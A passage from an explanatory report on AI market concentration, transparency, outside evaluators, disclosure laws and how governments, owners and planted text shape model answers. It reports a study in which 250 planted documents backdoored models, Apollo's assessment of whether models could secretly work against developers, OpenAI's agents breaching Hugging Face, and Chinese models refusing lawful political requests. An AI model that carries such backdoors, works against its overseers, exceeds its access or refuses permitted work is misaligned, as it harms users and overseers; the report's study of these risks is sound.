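How far an operator could sway opinion or prices depends on how many people use its models and what alternatives they have. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell AI or invest in it, and an operator's apparent reach varies a good deal depending on whether the figures are based on people, money or text.

### Shares of users, spending and computing power

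OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used its assistant, ChatGPT, every week. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Microsoft, a part-owner of OpenAI, that AI had gained 1.2 billion users in three years. If both figures are roughly right, ChatGPT reached most AI users each week, though many of them also used other assistants.

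Drawing on a survey of about 500 American managers, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which it ranked first with 40%. It also estimated that OpenAI's share fell from about half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, which suggests that a leader can lose its position quickly even while a few companies continue to hold most of the market.

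Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models, look very different. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens (short pieces of text) there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those came from Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Among businesses on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

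Providers of closed models, whose parameters are unpublished, took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open-weight models processed roughly a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). If their share was also a third from May to September, closed models cost about 12 times as much per token on average, and developers still thought them worth buying for some of their work.

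Neither tokens nor revenue measures how many people a model could influence. A program that sorts invoices can use millions of tokens without influencing anyone. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that open models lead in tokens but not in requests. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. Among large enterprises in general, 73% had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so at least 30% used both.

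Training a competing model takes a great deal of computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies owned 80% of the capacity in their dataset of large AI computing clusters, up from 40% in 2019. The United States hosted about 75% of that capacity and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and these figures don't show how much any one company holds. Some leading developers rent capacity from competitors. Anthropic, for example, uses chips owned by Google and Amazon, which are both investors in it.

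### AI summaries and visits to original sources

Many people now read an AI system's account of the news without visiting the site that reported it. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, describes AI systems as new gatekeepers between publishers and their audiences. Weekly use of AI tools to find information doubled within a year, reaching 24% of the general population and 40% of people aged 18 to 24 by December 2025.

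Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of summaries, because Google shows them more often for questions that a few sentences can answer.

Şimşek also cites a Reuters Institute forecast that search engines will send publishers over 40% less traffic within three years. The forecast reflects the expectations of news executives, whose industry wants payment from AI companies. But publishers saw similar falls over the previous three years, when traffic from Facebook fell by 43% and from X by 46%.

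Companies that run AI news summaries also decide how the news is worded. Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false alerts that carried its name, and Google has reportedly tested AI rewrites of publishers' headlines. Some publishers have secured deals that pay them for their work, but these are mostly large publishers with lawyers and bargaining power.

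A decline in visits matters for opinion as well as publishers' income. In the earlier example of an AI that edits everyone's messages, newspapers with a fixed position cut the AI's influence by about two-thirds, but they can do this only if people still read them.

### How quickly competitors catch up

The leading model changes often. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

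Still, the lead changes hands among very few companies. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes the use of open models as highly concentrated too, though far more companies make them.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each open-weight model, he counted the time between the release of its weights and the release of an earlier, publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed version of Artificial Analysis's tests. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and between two and six months for most other major open models.

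The lag between open and closed models is smallest on the day an open model is released, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337. A closed model had first reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over time, and put it at four months for the period since January 2026.

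The measured lag of open models depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks. According to FutureSearch, the American government's evaluators also put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports a British government analysis that found the gap in cybersecurity narrowed during 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open models.

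A delay of four to ten months would matter a lot to someone bargaining against a stronger agent, but less to someone who wants a summary of the news, which last year's best model can already write. Such a model is also cheap. Business Standard reported that output of GPT-4's quality cost about $0.40 per million tokens, down from about $20 three years earlier, and attributed the fall largely to open models. These figures come from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models and whose chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy.

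Open weights protect users in a way that competing services can't, because no developer can alter or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. @IT gives the example of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which tried to use closed models when it suffered a cyberattack. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, for its defence.

However, few people can run the best open models themselves. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most users of a large open model therefore rely on a company that hosts it. They can switch hosts, which limits any one host's power over them, but each host can read what they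 send and change the system prompt.

The supply of new open models also depends on a few companies and two governments. @IT reports that Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, has turned to closed models, and that Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened their licences. China supports several of its open developers with state money. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the US government considered a ban and decided against it.

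### What operators learn from users

The operator of a hosted assistant receives everything its users type. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default. Some allowed users to opt out, and business customers generally had stronger privacy protections.

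Operators can also study conversations in bulk. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers and outside economists used AI classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by topic and purpose. No person read the conversations, which protected users' privacy, and the public learned a good deal from the results about what people do with AI. But only OpenAI can run another such analysis, and it chooses what to study and whether to publish the results.

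These records may help closed developers stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train models directly on user feedback, which would be an example of the data advantage Nottingham describes. When people run an open model on their own machines, its developer learns nothing from their use, which is good for their privacy but leaves the developer at a disadvantage.

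### What outsiders learn about operators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its main sources of training data or the default system prompt of at least one product. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports, gathered public information on the six that did not, and let companies respond to the findings.

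The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI, which makes Grok, and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. These results date from December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported them as the latest edition in October 2026.

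The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the fall reflects changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and added companies that disclose little. In 2024 every company had submitted a report, which it could use to reveal new facts, but in 2025 the researchers compiled the information on some companies themselves. However, the added companies cannot explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Some companies also stopped publishing specific facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used in training, but did not do so in 2025.

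Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Outsiders would need the information about use and economic effects to judge an operator's influence. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the nine others. They scored about five times as many points on average for disclosing the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers can demand answers before signing a contract, unlike people who use a free assistant.

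Publishing a model's weights does not make its developer open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data.

The index weights every indicator equally, so a company gains as much from disclosing its water use as from publishing a system prompt. A company can therefore score highly without disclosing the information most relevant to centralised control.

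Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally but have not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which private information could appear in the public report. Raschka's lag is the gap between open models and publicly available closed models, so it may understate how far ahead a company's own staff are.

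Developers also offer some models only to organisations they approve. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers, PYMNTS reports. The usual reason is that a model that finds software flaws for defenders would also find them for attackers. This concern is serious, since GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. But the limit also lets the developer decide who gets the advantage, and researchers outside the approved group cannot check what the model does.

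### Inspectors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company's stated aim is to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. METR works under an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily, whereas bank examiners have legal powers.

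METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The public therefore sees METR's conclusions and some of the evidence. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, does need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

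METR has no access to customer data. This keeps another organisation from reading it, but also prevents METR, which mainly studies whether models might behave dangerously, from examining what Anthropic could learn about its users.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the agreements give them less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

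Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

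The public may learn less from some of the other assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the research teams' members and can choose which staff the teams meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the claim about staff.

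Inspectors can also have access to more material than they can analyse. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and another researcher spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer stay and more staff would help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which also makes it less dependent on the companies it examines.

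The companies have some reason to be cautious about access, because each additional group of inspectors gives thieves another place to look for their secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### What the law makes public

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure from every large developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Companies may remove trade secrets from these documents.

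Other information under SB 53 goes only to officials. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

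New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes a similar division. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Training data is one of the topics on which companies disclose least. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, although they have until August 2027 to do so for models already on the market in August 2025. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office fuller technical documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

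California and the EU classify AI models partly by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure it labels speculative, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If those estimates are right, neither reaches California's threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro would also fall just short of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, though the European Commission can designate smaller models.

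None of the three laws requires operators to publish their system prompts, which Tsirtsis and colleagues used to trace Grok's slant on abortion to one sentence. The laws also don't give outsiders access to what an operator has learned from its users as a group. European data-protection law lets people demand a copy of their own data, including their conversations, but that is little help against inverse selection.

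## How companies and governments shape what models say

A system prompt is one of several things that shape a model's answers. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the model picks up facts and opinions common there. They then train it on example answers and on judgements of its own answers, which teaches it how to respond and what to refuse. The operator adds the system prompt, and many assistants also search the web and base their answers on what they find. A government can influence any of these stages by regulating operators or by setting conditions on what its agencies buy.

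An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. Changing what a model learned in training is slower and more expensive. Outsiders can also influence training, because text they publish on the web may end up in the training data even if the operator does not know who wrote it or why.

### State media in the training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies of whether governments that control their press also influence AI models. Five of them concern China, where the state scripts or selects some of what the news media publish.

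The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents whose wording matched state-coordinated articles. They found about 3.1 million in Chinese, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, a rate about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

Companies rarely publish the training text of commercial models, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested those models indirectly. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed these phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web, so their training text probably included state-coordinated media.

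The third study was an experiment in which researchers further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

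This experiment is the paper's best evidence that state media can cause a slant, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The experimental model was trained on the articles last and in concentrated form, whereas a developer mixes them with a vast amount of other text.

In the next two studies, the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know which language each answer had come from judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The difference also appeared with questions that real users had asked, and was greater in larger models. The researchers found similar differences for questions about Russia and North Korea.

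The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Models' answers in the country's own language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English where the press was less free, but the language made little difference where the press was free. This is a correlation, and state media may not be the whole explanation. People who live under a controlled press may also praise their government on their own websites, out of conviction or fear, and models would learn from that too.

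If the explanation is right, a government can influence the answers of a foreign company's model without any control over the company. It can do so unintentionally, since the articles in these studies were presumably written for people. Waight and colleagues worry that governments now have more reason to do it deliberately.

A dataset released in October 2026 shows how unevenly state media is spread across languages. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open collection of web text. They included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

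State media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl of the web, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. More than half of those Uyghur pages came from controlled outlets, which supplied about a tenth of all the pages in that language. State media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and almost the same share of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all the state media pages in Nynorsk came from independent broadcasters.

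Among English-language pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues trace this to two changes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024, many independent outlets began blocking the programs that collect web text, and the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets fell much less. News publishers have good reasons to withhold their work from AI companies that don't pay for it, but this leaves government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining pages.

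The figures depend on how the outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied labels from 2025 to every year, and those labels count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled, while earlier labels did not. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Counting by website probably also misses much state media content. Only 0.2% of the Chinese pages came from state media sites, compared with the 1.64% of documents that Waight and colleagues matched by wording. They used a different collection, but the gap is also likely due to ordinary sites reprinting state articles.

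### Later training and refusals

Training text can also carry a slant that no government put there. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the datasets behind three open models and used AI classifiers to label the documents' politics. Most documents had no political content. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 1.7 to 1 in every dataset, and by 6.3 to 1 in a set of example answers for later training. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88, and most models already showed these stances before later training. The web datasets resembled one another, which may be why Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar slants in models from different companies.

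Developers can still use further training to change a model's political answers on purpose. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model. Perplexity had trained it to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. People who used DeepSeek's own service still got DeepSeek's version.

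Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models' refusals reflect the priorities of Chinese censorship. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the place names and the word for the government differed between versions.

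Four leading Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests that were set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The models also refused 60% of requests to organise other people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused requests to organise support for the government more often (54%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). Researchers have found that China's internet censors similarly leave up much criticism but remove posts that could lead people to organise. An assistant that discourages organising could contribute to lock-in by helping to preserve the existing arrangement, even if it allows some complaint.

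Rewording a request often gets around the restrictions. On a separate set of requests, an automated search for alternative wordings got the Chinese models to answer 74.5% of those they had first refused in English. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 percentage points smaller than in English, partly because the models sidestepped requests instead of refusing them in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones. An audit that counted only refusals would miss these evasions.

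Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese law caused the pattern. American models showed a weaker version of it, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Training text, the developers' general caution and the law could all have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, is the best-documented case of a company changing a model's political answers through its system prompt. In February 2025 users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI removed it after they complained. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Fortune, 2025). Euronews (2025) then found that Grok again named Musk as the biggest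 spreader of disinformation on X.

Early on 14 May, someone altered the prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or a picture of a dog, and a New York Times reporter documented this the same day. xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the old prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process.

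In July 2025, an update caused Grok to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company apologised and said that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. It ran experiments to find which lines were responsible and blamed three, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). But the software developer Simon Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published history of prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand, so outsiders could not rely on it to show what instructions Grok had received.

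xAI's explanations leave open who wanted the changes in February and May. If they are true, one employee was able to alter what Grok told people across X, so the power existed even though the company's leaders had not chosen to use it.

The evidence that Musk used that power himself is stronger. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

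The New York Times measured the broader shift by asking Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive system prompts. By 11 July, the changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which suggests that the instructions caused the shift. Outsiders had spotted the bizarre answers within hours, but this analysis of the gradual shift appeared almost two months later. Like the audit of X's "Explain this post", it depended on knowing the prompts.

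The prompts could not make Grok say whatever Musk wanted. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. This is what one would expect if models get many of their stances from the training text, as Ceron and colleagues found.

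xAI may also have used methods that leave no trace in a prompt. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that the company might have trained the model further, but nobody outside xAI could check.

### Retrieved sources

An owner's opinions can also affect a model's answers through the sources the model retrieves, even if nobody has asked for this. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI then added an instruction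 to rely on independent analysis.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval more systematically with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered after reading state media from the countries involved. The articles shifted the answers towards the publishing country's claims. English-language articles, which governments aim mainly at foreigners, had the strongest effect. When the models read articles from all the rival claimants together, their answers were more consistent across languages.

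State media also made the models' answers less accurate in half of the settings tested, while reading Wikipedia made them more accurate in nearly all. But the researchers took the correct answers from Wikipedia, so the comparison favours Wikipedia. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may give less weight to a government's claims.

### Pressure from the US government

Democratic governments can also press companies to change their models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. The administration presents the order as a customer's requirements for what it buys, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private buyers.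 Vendors can comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and other documentation to the agency.

Critics reply that officials will decide what counts as neutral. They add that a developer may find it easier to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. The order gives the government some leverage over what models say, but outsiders would find it hard to show that a particular answer had changed because of it.

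The US government's dispute with Anthropic is over how the military may use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a firm from defence work.

Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its views when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California agreed with Anthropic about a parallel designation under a different law. The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in September and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November,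 according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Both sides have a serious point about centralised control. A company that can change a model after the army has come to depend on it has unelected power over the army. But a government that can penalise a developer for refusing certain uses removes one of the few checks on how the state uses AI. The designation shows that the US government has used its power against a company, but not that it has changed what Claude tells the public. Musk's changes to Grok, by contrast, did alter its answers. Anthropic was at least able to argue its case in court and won part of it.

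### Government systems that watch people

Governments also run AI systems that affect what they know about people, not what people hear. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six, none of them a chatbot:

| System | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identify suspects in public |
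| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Recommended military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police and civilian records |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by facial recognition |

In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that help a government coerce people or avoid being held to account, such as linked databases, vague rules and safeguards that staff can ignore. A system's purpose can also change. The authorities introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

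The Chinese and Russian systems were the most centralised, with few institutions able to block the executive, while the American system was the most fragmented. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get round state laws, and police who search the records often give only a vague reason. Responsibility is so divided between the company, its customers and the police that the network is hard to regulate or dismantle. Dividing ownership of the data may therefore do little to protect people if the police can still search everyone's records.

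The comparison does not show that the risk is equal in democracies and autocracies. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left the features that restrain it for later work, and six cases are too few to show how common either kind is. Officials formally shut down only Amsterdam's system, after audits found that it was biased. That is an example of a democracy correcting a mistake, but most of the other systems are still expanding.

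### Planted text

People who control neither a company nor a government can also try to steer a model. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, although few people seem to read it. Some researchers think its real purpose is to get those claims into AI systems. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims a third of the time.

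A study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in Harvard's Misinformation Review found a much lower rate. Four chatbots repeated false claims in about 5% of their answers and referred to the network in 8%, mostly when few better sources covered the subject. NewsGuard had based its questions on claims the network was spreading, which probably explains much of the difference. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so neither result shows that the network's content was in their training data.

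A small amount of planted training text may be enough to change what a model says. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, up to the largest model they tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Changing what a model says about a war is harder than triggering gibberish, but the 6,400 articles in Waight and colleagues' experiment were also a tiny amount compared with the text on the web.

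Developers can filter out such text, but to do so they have to decide what a model should not learn. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered training data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde blocked sites known for spreading propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted that text by topic and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. A filter that works by topic would also have removed accurate reporting on the war and anything Russian dissidents had written about it.

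## Scenario arguments and expert surveys on catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it could affect about a tenth of the world's population but would still allow recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of existential risk include a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all real influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it.

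Losing influence for twenty years would be terrible but would not meet that definition. Anyone who argues that centralised control could be an existential catastrophe therefore has to explain both how it would come about and why it would last.

### Rulers who no longer need supporters

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can desert or overthrow them. A dictator would no longer need this coalition if AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and faithfully obeyed him.

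This argument requires AI that can replace nearly everyone whose refusal would matter and that obeys the ruler. The AI might not obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that company insiders or foreign hackers might take over an automated army, for example through hidden instructions. But such a takeover would only change who commanded the army.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to ordinary governments. States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive, because they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and because people who pay little tax take less part in politics. Taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it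 was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, but it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Rulers also depend on subordinates for information. In Mao's China, officials misled the central government by exaggerating harvests, and a policeman who sympathises with protesters can leave names out of his report. If AI systems read messages and watched cameras directly, subordinates would lose the power to misreport as well as the power to refuse orders. Opponents of a regime need to know how many others would join them before they take risks. A ruler who controlled the communication channels could learn how many would join and hide it from the opponents.

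Such a ruler would still have to trust the AI's reports. If he could not check them, he would depend on the engineers who maintain the system, or on a system that nobody fully understands, instead of on thousands of officials.

### Checks that survive on paper

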